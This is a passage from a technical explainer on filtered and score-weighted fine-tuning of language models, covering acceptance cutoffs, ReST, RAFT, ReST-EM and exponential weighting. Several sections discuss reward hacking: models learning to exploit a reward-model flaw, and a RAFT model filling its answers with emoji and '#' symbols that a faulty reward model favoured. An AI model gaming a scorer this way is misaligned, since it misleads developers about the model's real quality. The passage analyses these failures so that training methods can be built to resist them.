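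The general name for this problem is reward hacking: a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer. Liu and colleagues criticise the practice of keeping the top k of N responses because it "trusts the reward model too much without any regularization". In the closing-line example, their randomised acceptance rule would dilute the flawed responses with others that scored a little lower, but it would still favour the flawed ones, since they have the highest scores. (ReST, which filters repeatedly with a rising cutoff, showed a gap between reward scores and human ratings.)

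Random errors are easier to reduce, because averaging repeated scores partly cancels them. If a judge's score has a correlation of 0.7 with quality and its errors are independent from one call to the next, averaging four calls raises the correlation to 0.89. The gain in quality at a 10% acceptance rate then rises from 1.23 to 1.56 standard deviations. Averaging doesn't fix the closing-line flaw, because the reward model makes the same mistake every time. A second scorer with different weaknesses might catch it.

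Another consistent error is a preference for long answers, which may have affected the judge in Shen's comparisons. If a developer uses the same judge to filter the data and test the model, the extra length counts as improvement. For audio generation, Tian and colleagues filtered with Qwen3-235B and evaluated with Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-4o, so their model couldn't gain from matching preferences unique to the filter. Using different judges doesn't protect the evaluation against flaws they share, and all of them may well prefer longer answers.

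### Success by luck

Even an accurate score can mislead if the same choice can lead to different outcomes. An agent's search query may return a useful page one time and not the next, and a program may pass or fail a test that depends on timing. The score measures only one outcome, which may differ from the usual one.

When outcomes are simply success or failure, filtering still favours better choices. A blog post, ml-notes' *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, works through the case of a model that picks one of several actions. If the starting model chooses action a with probability π₀(a), and that action succeeds with probability Q(a), then successful attempts contain it in proportion to the product of the two. A perfectly fitted model therefore learns

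π(a) = π₀(a) · Q(a) / V

where V is the starting model's overall success rate. Suppose two equally likely actions succeed 60% and 40% of the time. After training, the model chooses the first action 60% of the time and the second 40%, and its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The starting rate was 0.50. Always choosing the first action would give 0.60, so one round of filtering achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement.

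The success rate can't fall, because the new rate is the average of Q² divided by the average of Q, which equals V + Var(Q)/V. In this example the variance is 0.01 and V is 0.50, so the gain is 0.02. ml-notes extends the proof to tasks with many steps, where Q is the chance of eventual success after taking an action in a given situation. The author first set out to prove the opposite, expecting that training only on successes would give actions credit for good luck.

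That expectation is right for graded outcomes. Suppose one action always earns 5, while the other earns 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3. If the starting model picks each action half the time, the cutoff determines which one it learns to prefer.

| Cutoff | Share of the certain 5 | Share of the gamble | Average outcome after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% | 4.0 |
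| 5 | 77% | 23% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |

With the cutoff at 6, only successful gambles pass, so every accepted attempt has a score of 10. But the trained model, which now always gambles, averages 3. The mean recorded score of the accepted attempts still can't be lower than the starting mean, but this guarantee applies to the trained model only if the same response always earns the same score.

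A lenient cutoff can fail in the opposite way. In another example from ml-notes, one action always earns 1, while the other averages 10 but earns nothing nine times out of ten. A model that picks each equally often averages 5.5 before training. If every attempt with a positive reward passes, regardless of the reward's size, the certain action passes ten times as often, and the trained model averages only 1.8.

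The harm is limited when all successes are worth nearly the same. ml-notes considers tasks where success earns a reward of 1, multiplied by γ for every step taken, and failure earns nothing. If an attempt lasts at most T steps, training on all the successes leaves the model with at least γ^T times its starting reward. If γ is 0.99 and T is 20, the model keeps at least about 82% of that reward.

### How strictness magnifies chance

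*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* finds the same weakness in a method closely related to filtering. A developer labels each attempt with its total score, trains a model on all of them, including the low-scoring ones a filter would delete, and then asks the model for a high score. With unlimited data, the model multiplies the probability of each action by how often that action led to exactly the requested score. Filtering follows the same formula, except that it uses how often the action led to a score that reached the cutoff.

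In one of the paper's examples, a model chooses between an action that always earns slightly less than 1 and an action that occasionally earns 1 but usually earns nothing. If the certain reward is 0.9 and the gamble succeeds 10% of the time, a model asked for a score of 1 gambles every time, and its average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A cutoff between 0.9 and 1 would have the same effect.

In a second example, every outcome is either a success or a failure. The starting model chooses an action that succeeds 90% of the time in a tenth of cases and one that succeeds 10% of the time in the rest, so it succeeds 18% of the time overall. Asking for success makes it choose each action equally often, which raises its success rate to 50%. The argument for binary outcomes predicts this large improvement, but always choosing the better action would succeed 90% of the time. The model falls short of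 that because its strong initial preference for the worse action offsets the evidence in the outcomes.

The paper also proves a limit on how far the achieved score can fall below the requested one:

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here ε is the chance that an action has something other than its usual result, α is the minimum chance that an attempt earns the requested score, and H is the number of steps. Results for imitating the top fraction of attempts are essentially the same, except that α is now the minimum chance of reaching the cutoff from any situation. If ε is zero, there is no shortfall.

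The term ε/α explains why luck matters more under a strict cutoff, even though the environment is just as predictable. In a one-step task where 1% of actions have an unusual result, those results can account for at most 2% of the accepted set if half of all attempts pass. If only 1% pass, they could account for the whole set.

Many language tasks have no randomness of this kind. The same solution to a mathematics problem always gets the same mark, so ε is zero and a model that reproduced its accepted solutions would always pass on that problem. Luck can still matter when the model generalises, because a solution that guesses the right answer after muddled reasoning passes. The model may then learn to guess on new problems, where it will usually be wrong.

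In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, responses could easily pass by luck when lists were short. A random order puts the right video first in a list of ten 10% of the time, so eight independent random orders would succeed at least once for 57% of such lists. The models succeeded about as often (62.1% and 54.3%). For lists of 100, random orders would succeed for 8% of prompts, compared with 12.8% and 14.1% for the models. A model's eight responses to one prompt resemble each other, so we can't tell from this comparison how many passes were lucky. It does suggest that passing was the weakest evidence of good reasoning on short lists, whose accepted rationales were over-represented in training.

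Scoring an attempt as a whole can also make good steps fail. In an experiment from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, a point moved around a plane, earning a reward inside a central goal and a penalty in the ring around it. The training data consisted of random walks. Those that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so their total scores were often negative, while a walk that never went near the goal scored zero. Models trained on this data to produce high scores failed to earn a positive total. A top-fraction filter would have the same problem, because it would rank many walks that missed the goal above walks that reached it.

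### Averaging over similar attempts

One remedy is to score each type of choice by its average outcome before deciding which individual attempt to keep. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train a model to recognise when it needs to look something up. Three copies of the model answer factual questions together. One receives the question but has no tools, so it asks the other two, one of which can search Wikipedia and the other a database of medical abstracts. Each helper can search, answer from memory, or mark its answer as uncertain. The group's reward is the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, minus a small penalty for each search.

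A plain filter would often favour guessing here. Suppose the group makes 32 attempts at a question, guessing in 24 and searching in eight. Guesses are right a quarter of the time and searches three quarters of the time, so each approach produces six correct answers. If a correct answer scores 1 and searching subtracts 0.05, a correct guess scores 1 and a correct search 0.95, so keeping the best of the 32 would teach the model to guess.

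Eisenstein and colleagues group the attempts by their sequence of actions, such as asking, searching and answering, and choose the sequence with the highest average reward. In the example, they would choose searching, which averages 0.70, over guessing, which averages 0.25. If the chosen sequence's average is above the cutoff, which they set at 0.1, they keep its best single attempt for training. Otherwise they drop the question. Given a choice between a certain 5 and a gamble that averages 3, the same procedure would keep the certain 5 at any cutoff below 5.

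After three rounds of this training, the helper with access to Wikipedia searched on 48% of questions in PopQA, a test about lesser-known people and things. The untrained model, prompted with examples, had searched on almost all of them. The word-overlap score fell only from 0.338 to 0.321. On medical questions, where Wikipedia was often the wrong source, searches fell from 97% to 18% and the score rose from 0.423 to 0.538. Pilot runs with a cutoff of 0.5 gave broadly similar results. Eisenstein and colleagues don't report how a plain filter performed on the same attempts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from averaging.

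Luck can also affect which sequence the method chooses. If a sequence occurs only once, its average is that single outcome, so one lucky success can beat a sequence that succeeded in seven of eight attempts. Requiring a minimum number of attempts per sequence would reduce this risk but require more sampling. Within the chosen sequence, the method keeps the attempt with the highest reward, so it can keep wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Extending the method to ordinary written solutions would also require a way to decide which ones use the same approach, since two long texts almost never match word for word.

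## Raising the cutoff over repeated rounds

After fine-tuning a model on its accepted responses, a developer can sample from the new model, filter the samples and train again. How much another round helps depends on whether the cutoff rises and on how close the last round's training came to its target.

### Repeated cuts in theory

If the model fits the filtered data perfectly, a second round at the same absolute cutoff changes nothing. After one round with the cutoff at 4, the five-grade model produces only responses graded 4 (67%) or 5 (33%). Every new sample passes, so the new target is the distribution the model already has.

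Raising the cutoff changes the model again. A second round with a cutoff of 5 accepts a third of the new responses and leaves only 5s. A single round at 5 would have had the same target distribution, because any response that reaches the last cutoff also reaches the earlier ones. The KL divergences of the two rounds, 1.20 and 1.10 nats, add up to the single round's 2.30 nats.

A quantile cutoff rises by itself as the model improves. If each round keeps the top fraction p of the current model's responses and no scores tie, k rounds have the same target as one cut at pᵏ, and the total distance from the starting model is

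KL = k · log(1/p)

Collecting K accepted responses takes K/pᵏ samples with a single cut at pᵏ, and kK/p in total over k rounds that each collect K. The table assumes normally distributed scores, a top-20% cutoff and 1,000 accepted responses per round.

| Rounds | Equivalent single cut | Gain in mean score (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Samples over all rounds | Samples for the single cut |
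|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.40 | 1.61 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.15 | 3.22 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.74 | 4.83 | 15,000 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 3.23 | 6.44 | 20,000 | 625,000 |

Each round adds less than the one before, because the remaining scores lie closer together. With only five grades, the process ends once every response scores 5, because a quantile rule can then only choose among ties at random.

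How many samples this saves depends on how well the model generalises. The second round samples from a model that learned from 1,000 examples, so any mistakes in that fit carry over. A good but rare kind of response that the first batch missed may never appear in later rounds.

Keeping a fixed fraction also guarantees that every round has a training set. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* gives this as the practical reason for rules such as best-of-n.

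### ReST and its rising cutoff

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method with a rising cutoff. The team worked at Google on machine translation and used a reward model, Metric X, that scores a translation without a human reference.

ReST alternates between Grow steps and Improve steps. In a Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence, and the developer adds them to the original human translations and scores them all. In an Improve step, the developer keeps the translations whose reward exceeds the cutoff and fine-tunes the model on them with the ordinary SFT loss. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, reusing the same translations with a higher cutoff each time, so the developer doesn't have to generate new translations for every round of training.

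The first cutoff has to exceed the mean reward of the pool. Gulcehre and colleagues argue that a model trained on the examples above this cutoff must score higher on average than the model before it. The rule is stricter than necessary for that improvement, since any cutoff that rejects something raises the mean, but it ensures that every accepted translation is better than average. In the five-grade example, where the mean is 3.0, the first cutoff would keep only the 4s and 5s.

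With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the cutoffs were taken from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99. A cutoff of 0.0 keeps the full dataset, and runs with fewer steps skipped the lowest values. Each higher cutoff leaves a smaller dataset, which a language model can quickly overfit. To limit this, each Improve step continues from the previous model at a lower learning rate.

A small model wrote 100 candidate English translations for each German sentence, about 16 million in all. The table gives average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

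| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four cuts | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three cuts | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |

Training on unfiltered samples added only one point. In theory a model gains nothing from imitating itself, but Gulcehre and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours the model's more probable translations and may explain the gain. Applying four cutoffs to the same samples added 5.9 points. The second Grow step added another 5.3 points, although it doubled the number of samples. On a private English-to-Chinese dataset, a second Grow step added 0.8 points.

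The online method in the last row was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws new samples throughout training. It used 24 million samples, more than ReST with one Grow step. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's didn't change. A gain of 0.7 over the baseline is small for PPO, so the comparison may reflect this particular run more than reinforcement learning in general.

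The filtered model's score of 77.8 was also far below its theoretical target. The last of its four cutoffs was 0.95 or higher, so a perfect fit would bring the average above 95 if the two reward scales match. One reason for the gap may be that a single cutoff leaves some difficult sentences with no accepted translations. Another is that a small model can't reproduce the best of 100 attempts at every sentence, especially sentences it hasn't seen.

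All the Improve steps filter the same pool, so in theory a perfectly fitted model would depend only on the last cutoff. Any benefit from raising the cutoff gradually must therefore come from the training process. For example, training on a larger set first could give the model a better starting point for the small final set.

### Human ratings and the plain loss

Human raters, who scored translations from 0 to 6, preferred every version of ReST to the supervised baseline, but their ranking of the versions differed from the ranking by reward score. A second Grow step raised reward scores, yet Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that a single Grow step is best by human judgment.

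They suggest that the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations become less like those it was trained on. It was already imperfect, since its scores varied widely among translations that people rated 3 or lower and sometimes rose when a translation repeated a sentence. They propose having people rate samples from the latest model and updating the reward model on those ratings between Grow steps.

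The closing-line example, in which 2% of responses exploit a flaw in the reward model, shows how repeated rounds can produce this pattern. Suppose each round keeps the top half of the current model's responses, which is not a strict cutoff by itself. The share that exploits the flaw doubles each round, reaching 64% after the fifth, and after the sixth every response exploits it. The gain in true quality is 0.78 standard deviations after one round, 1.20 after two and 1.45 after three. It then falls to 1.44, 0.94 and finally zero, although the reward model's score never decreases.

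ReST allows any loss on the filtered data, so Gulcehre and colleagues compared plain SFT with three offline reinforcement-learning losses, which use the rewards in more detail. Plain SFT gave the highest reward scores on both public datasets. Two other approaches, Q-learning and training on responses labelled with their rewards, did not notably improve on the supervised baseline.

Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning value functions, which estimate how much reward a partly written translation will eventually receive. But training with the plain loss can also overfit the reward model. B-VMPO, one of the reinforcement-learning losses, includes a penalty on KL divergence and did well with human raters. The plain loss is therefore better at raising the reward model's score, but a higher score doesn't always mean a translation that people prefer.

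### RAFT keeps the same fraction

A few months before ReST, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) described *RAFT*, a method with no cutoff to schedule. Each round samples K responses to each prompt in a new batch of 2,048, keeps the best response to each prompt and fine-tunes the current model on them. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST with one Improve step per Grow step and a cutoff at a fixed quantile. The main version of RAFT ranks responses within each prompt, so it is best-of-n selection with an acceptance rate of 1/K.

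Dong and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-7B with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At a sampling temperature of 0.85, the average reward rose from 0.772 to 2.180 with K = 8 samples per prompt, 2.251 with K = 16 and 2.329 with K = 32. Stricter selection needed fewer rounds. In timed runs at temperature 1, training levelled off after 15 to 18 rounds with K = 8 and after 10 to 12 with K = 16 or 32. Raising K from 8 to 32 therefore increased the total training time by only about 40%, from 5 hours to 7.05. When people compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts, they preferred the K = 32 model 40 times and the K = 8 model 24 times, with 36 ties.

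In theory, choosing the best of 8 responses from a model that already writes best-of-8 responses amounts to choosing the best of 64, so 15 rounds would match the best of 8¹⁵, or about 35 trillion. The trained models didn't reach even the best-of-8 level that one perfect round would produce, as the next table shows.

| K | Temperature | Best of K from the starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
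| 8 | 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.198 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.180 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.143 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.294 |

The two reward columns may not use the same prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The pattern is still plausible, because a model trained on one good response to each of 2,048 prompts can learn general habits, such as giving more detail, but can't learn what the best of eight answers to a new prompt would be. Later rounds in RAFT seem to bring the model closer to the first round's target without producing the theoretical gains from repeated cuts.

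Dong and colleagues also reproduced the split between reward and quality. They treated their usual reward model as the true standard and trained on scores from two weaker ones. The true reward rose at first, then fell while the weaker model's score kept rising or stayed roughly level. The fall was large with the weaker of the two models and much smaller with the other. It usually began when the training score levelled off or rose more slowly, so they recommend stopping training early.

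In an earlier run, the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to answers containing emoji and the # symbol, and the language model soon used them throughout its answers. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the accepted set quickly became less varied. They cleaned or deleted the affected responses before training, which is easy when filtering and training are separate steps.

### Rounds with a right-or-wrong score

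When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the cutoff cannot be made stricter. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted ReST to this case in *Beyond Human Data*. They named their version ReST-EM after expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a distribution and fitting a model to it. They applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models on mathematics and programming problems, fine-tuning them once after each round of sampling.

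ReST-EM limits repetition in two ways, one of which is to keep at most 10 correct solutions per problem for training. The model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. If it solves one mathematics problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the cap reduces the ratio of their solutions in the training set from 9:1 to roughly 3:1.

The other limit is that each round restarts from the original base model and fine-tunes it on the newest samples, while ReST continues from the last fine-tuned model. In a direct comparison, both versions did about equally well on APPS, the programming problems they trained on, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. Continuing from the last fine-tuned model apparently let the other model specialise too much.

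Zeng and colleagues train continuously instead of restarting each round. They argue that restarting doesn't scale to large datasets and that continuous training is closer to reinforcement learning. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) offers both options. It describes restarting as more stable, and continuous training as having a chance of larger long-term gains but a risk that errors compound.

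Even with both limits, repeated rounds soon stopped helping. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy didn't. On APPS, which has 2,342 training problems, test accuracy fell in the second round. On MATH, which has 7,500, it was 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples per problem gave 40.3%, so fresh samples from a better model helped slightly more than extra samples from the original one. The 1.6-point difference could be partly chance, since Singh and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly when they doubled the number of questions in another test and blamed variation between runs.

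The idealised mathematics doesn't predict any gain from the later rounds, because every solution should already pass. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, start from this mismatch. With unlimited data, a single round would guarantee an average score at or above the cutoff, whatever the starting model, which they call inconsistent with practice. They therefore calculate what a round guarantees with a limited number of questions. For right-or-wrong scores, and leaving out a small correction, the result is

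V′ ≥ 1 − γ − a/√V

where V is the share of answers the current model gets right and V′ the share after the next round. The constant γ is the fraction of questions on which the model does unusually badly, and a falls as the number of questions per round grows. V appears on the right because a better model gets more of its answers accepted from the same questions, which gives the next round more training data.

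For example, let γ be 0 and a be 0.2. A model that starts at 30% is guaranteed at least 63% after one round, 75% after two and 77% after three, where the guarantee levels off. A model that starts below about 4% has too few accepted answers, so its guarantee gets worse with each round. Four times as many questions would halve a and raise the final level to about 89%. These numbers are worst-case guarantees with invented constants, so they don't predict a real model's accuracy. The example shows how repeated rounds at a fixed cutoff can help and then stall.

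When there is no cutoff to raise in the score, a developer can make the questions harder instead. Liu, Dong and colleagues prove that moving from easy to hard questions gives a better guarantee than using a constant mixture, provided the levels differ moderately in difficulty and each round has enough questions.

### Scheduled and adaptive cutoffs

The ReST experiments show that the schedule matters without showing which schedule is best. In one variant, Gulcehre and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each source sentence:

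τ = γ · (highest reward) + (1 − γ) · (mean reward)

Here γ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the constant in the guarantee. If a sentence's translations average 0.6 and the best scores 0.9, a γ of 0.5 puts the cutoff at 0.75. They raised γ at each Improve step and found that the number of steps and the choice of cutoffs greatly affected the final reward. In another variant, they kept only a top percentage of each sentence's translations. Rewards rose as that percentage shrank and levelled off below 10%.

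The method of Zeng and colleagues, which resets the cutoff before each round to maximise their balance score, lowered the cutoff slightly, whereas ReST raises it. The chosen cutoff was 0 in the first of nine rounds and −0.1 in every later round, while the chosen sampling temperature rose from 0.5 to about 1.1.

The two directions are compatible because the scores measure different things. A translation that scores 0.95 is supposed to be better than one that scores 0.8, so raising the cutoff should select better translations. The balance score counts only correct solutions and doesn't distinguish better ones among them. Early on, a weak model needs a strict filter to keep wrong solutions out. Later, most solutions are correct and variety is scarcer, which favours a looser filter and a higher temperature.

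Adjusting both settings raised accuracy to 53.8% on GSM8K and 27.8% on MATH, 0.7 and 2.8 points more than adjusting the temperature alone. The adaptive method also did better than the best combination Zeng and colleagues found in a grid search of fixed settings. This comparison is the best evidence here for adapting the settings during training, though on GSM8K nearly all of the gain came from adjusting the temperature.

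More recent work has added proposals but few comparisons. *Drop the Act* (2026) filters attempts during reinforcement learning by a score for how far a model's written reasoning is for show, where lower is better and attempts above the cutoff fail. It proposes tying the cutoff to the recent average reward r̄:

τ = 0.20 + 0.30 · (r̄ − 0.10)/0.30, held between 0.20 and 0.50

At an average reward of 0.11 the cutoff is 0.21, and at 0.18 it is 0.28. The filter starts strict and loosens as the model improves, as in the work of Zeng and colleagues. But *Drop the Act* only applied the formula to saved checkpoints from a finished run. At one of them, the adaptive cutoff would have removed 21% of attempts, compared with 13% for a fixed cutoff of 0.5. The paper leaves to future work whether the adaptive cutoff produces a better model.

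*DeepSearch* (2025) uses a fixed cutoff to filter problems rather than responses. After each round of reinforcement learning, it keeps the problems the model solves in less than 25% of four attempts, meaning those it fails all four times. The set still changes as the model learns. The paper calls adaptive cutoffs promising but avoids them because they would add more settings to tune and make it harder to tell what caused an improvement.

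With a quantile-style rule, the developer has to choose how much data to keep each round. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a reward model repeatedly on labels that the model itself produced, keeping only the labels it is most confident about. Retaining 500,000 examples per round gave better results on two benchmarks than retaining 300,000 or 700,000. The amount was the same in every round, so the experiment doesn't test whether changing it between rounds would help.

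*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025), the successor to ReST, drops the rising cutoff and uses two fixed thresholds on prompts, mainly for programming problems. The first removes prompts whose solutions all earn similar rewards, since there is little to learn from comparing them. The second selects the remaining prompts whose best solution scores high enough. The method cuts that solution off after a randomly chosen line, usually an early one, and adds the opening lines to the prompt. The model then writes new endings and learns from them through GRPO. It never trains to imitate the rest of the original solution.

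## Using the grades and the rejected samples

Whether a cutoff stays fixed or rises over several rounds, it gives every accepted response the same weight and every rejected response none. Score-weighted fine-tuning keeps the SFT loss but lets each response count in proportion to a function of its score:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ · log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

A plain cutoff is the special case where every weight wᵢ is 0 or 1. In general, a perfectly fitted model learns a distribution proportional to π₀(y) · w(y), so for a given π₀, the weights determine the ratio of grade-5 to grade-4 responses it writes.

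### Exponential weights

A standard choice of weight is w = exp(λs), where s is the score and λ is a positive number. Each extra point multiplies the weight by exp(λ). If λ is 1.79, a 5 counts six times as much as a 4 and 36 times as much as a 3. Weighting with this λ can be compared fairly with a cutoff of 4, because both move the model 1.20 nats from its starting point in the five-grade example.

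| Weights | 1s and 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s | Mean score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 4 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 33% | 4.33 | 30% of the pool |
| exp(1.79 × score) | 0.7% | 8% | 23% | 69% | 4.60 | 20% of the pool |

Exponential weights give a better average even though they let some 3s through, because they favour 5s over 4s. The price is a smaller effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same statistical precision:

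effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Ten equally weighted responses are equivalent to 10 training examples. If one of them counts ten times as much as each of the others, the ten are equivalent to 3.3 examples, because that response dominates every average. From a pool of 1,000 responses, the cutoff of 4 yields the equivalent of 300 training examples, and the exponential weights yield about 200.

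Each rule is the best possible at one of these two things. To see why no other weights can beat exponential ones on the mean, let q be the distribution they produce and r any other distribution. Writing out the KL divergences gives

λ · (mean under q − mean under r) = KL(q ‖ π₀) − KL(r ‖ π₀) + KL(r ‖ q)

If q and r are equally far from the starting model, the first two terms on the right cancel. The last term can't be negative, so q has the higher mean unless the two distributions are identical. For the cutoff of 4, KL(r ‖ q) is 0.47, and dividing it by 1.79 gives the 0.26-point difference between the two means.

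The proof for effective sample size starts by dividing every weight by the average weight. Call the result v(y), so that the learned distribution is q(y) = π₀(y) · v(y). The effective sample size, as a share of a large pool, is 1 divided by the average of v under q, while the KL divergence is the average of log v under q. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

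effective share ≤ exp(−KL)

with equality only if all the nonzero weights are equal. At 1.20 nats the limit is 30%, which the cutoff of 4 reaches. (Accepting only the 1s and 2s would reach it too, since they also make up 30% of responses. Among sets of that size, the one above the cutoff has the highest mean.)

How exponential weighting compares with a cutoff depends on how far the scores can spread. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and both rules have the same KL divergence. If the cutoff accepts a fraction p of the samples, exponential weights raise the mean by √(2 · log(1/p)) standard deviations, and their effective share of the samples is p².

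| Cutoff with the same KL divergence | Gain, cutoff | Gain, exponential | Effective share, cutoff | Effective share, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1.18 | 50% | 25% |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 2.15 | 10% | 1% |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 3.03 | 1% | 0.01% |

In the last row, a pool of 10,000 responses would be equivalent to a single example. A few responses with extreme scores get nearly all the weight, and if those scores are wrong, the model learns from the errors.

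The comparison changes when both methods have the same effective sample size. For a normal distribution and an effective share of 10%, exponential weights raise the mean by 1.52 standard deviations, less than the cutoff's 1.76. In the five-grade example, lowering λ to 1.31 restores the effective share to 30%. The mean is then 4.33, the same as the cutoff's, and the KL divergence is only 0.80 nats. Exponential weights do better here because the scale stops at 5, so many responses share the top weight.

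### A temperature in place of a cutoff

Exponential weights replace the cutoff with another setting that the developer has to tune, 1/λ, which is usually called the temperature. At a very high temperature all responses count equally, and at a very low one only the highest-scoring responses count. The temperature plays the same role as the weight on KL divergence in reinforcement learning.

A smooth weight removes the jump at the cutoff. For scores of 3.9, 4.1 and 5.0, a λ of 1.79 gives the 4.1 about 1.4 times the weight of the 3.9, and the 5.0 five times the weight of the 4.1. But noise in scores above the old cutoff now affects the weights. If the judge gives a 5.0 to a response that deserved a 4.1, the response gets five times the weight it should, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have given both scores the same weight.

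Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because exp(λ(s + k)) equals exp(λk) · exp(λs) and the factor exp(λk) cancels when the weights are rescaled. A uniformly generous judge therefore doesn't distort the weights, but a judge that is generous on one prompt and strict on another does, unless the developer rescales the weights separately for each prompt. Without that step, one extra point on every response to a prompt multiplies the prompt's share of the training weight by six.

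Judges also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Replacing each score with its percentile among the responses to the same prompt solves this problem. If percentiles run from 0 to 1 and there are no ties, the average weight is (e^λ − 1)/λ for every prompt and every judge. The effective share is (2/λ) · tanh(λ/2), or 20% when λ is 10. A developer could then keep the same temperature when changing judges. But percentiles discard the distances between scores, so eight nearly identical answers to a prompt get the same spread of weights as eight very different ones.

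Linear weights, which count each response in proportion to its score, are simpler, but their effect depends on where the scale starts. They raise the mean score by σ²/m, where m is the mean of the starting scores and σ their standard deviation. With grades of 1 to 5, the new mean is 3.40. Relabeling the same grades 0 to 4 gives the equivalent of 3.60 on the original scale, and relabeling them 11 to 15 gives 3.09.

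*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proves a general version of this. Adding a constant k to all rewards adds k · KL(π₀ ‖ π) to the loss, which pulls the trained model toward the model that generated the samples. Subtracting a constant pushes the two apart. Subtracting a large enough constant makes some weights negative, so training makes those responses less likely.

### Filtered SFT as a bound on reward

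Weights need not be an arbitrary choice, because filtered SFT already has a link to expected reward that suggests how to change it. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, build on older work in robotics and control to set out that link. Let J(π) be the chance that a response from model π reaches the cutoff. For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x, with equality at x = 1. Applying this to the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for each accepted response gives

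J(π) ≥ p · (1 + average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the accepted set)

On the right-hand side, training can change only the average of log π(y), which is the negative of the filtered loss. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate.

Before training, the ratio is 1 and the floor equals the true pass rate. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) derives a matching result for the training steps. The step in REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning method for such models, equals the filtered-SFT step multiplied by the share of samples that passed. The two methods therefore start in the same direction, but REINFORCE takes smaller steps when few samples pass.

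As the model moves away from its starting point, the floor falls further below the actual pass rate. With the cutoff at 4, p is 0.3, and a perfectly trained model passes every time, but the floor rises only from 30% to 66%. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT as a stable but loose bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The looseness does no harm in this example, because the model with the highest floor also has the highest pass rate.

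When the same choice can either succeed or fail, one round of filtering achieves only part of the possible improvement. In Qin and Springenberg's example, pulling a left lever succeeds half the time and pulling a right lever always succeeds. A model that starts out picking each equally often learns from filtered SFT to pull the right lever two thirds of the time, for a success rate of 83%.

Their remedy is to weight each accepted response by q(y)/π₀(y), where q is a recent copy of the model in training. These importance weights correct for the samples having come from a different model. After the first stage, the right lever has a weight of (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and the left lever a weight of 2/3. Training on the reweighted successes raises the right lever's share from 2/3 to 4/5, and the next update raises it to 8/9. Each update gives the same result as a fresh round of sampling and filtering,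 without drawing new samples.

If a given response always earns the same score, however, importance weights add nothing in theory. After a perfect fit to a cutoff of 4, all the weights are equal, so the balance of 4s and 5s doesn't change. When the fit is imperfect, the weights favour the accepted responses the model has learned fastest, which aren't necessarily the best ones. The weights can also become extreme for long responses, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token, so Qin and Springenberg limit how far they can move from 1.

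In their language-model experiment, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions written by a stronger model. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, the importance-weighted model scored 66.7% and ordinary SFT on the same data scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on MATH500 they were nearly equal.

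The weights in that experiment were approximate because Qin and Springenberg couldn't obtain the stronger model's probabilities and used their own starting model's instead. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used the method as a baseline and found that it behaved much like the paper's own method during training but had worse final results.

### Counting better responses more than once

The experiment on competition problems used no grades. To use grades, Qin and Springenberg replace the single cutoff with several and set the reward to the number of cutoffs a response reaches. With cutoffs at 4 and 5, each response graded 4 enters the training set once and each response graded 5 enters twice. In the five-grade example, the model then learns to write equal numbers of each. Compared with a single cutoff at 4, the mean grade rises from 4.33 to 4.50, the effective share falls only from 30%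 to 27%, and the KL divergence rises from 1.20 to 1.26 nats.

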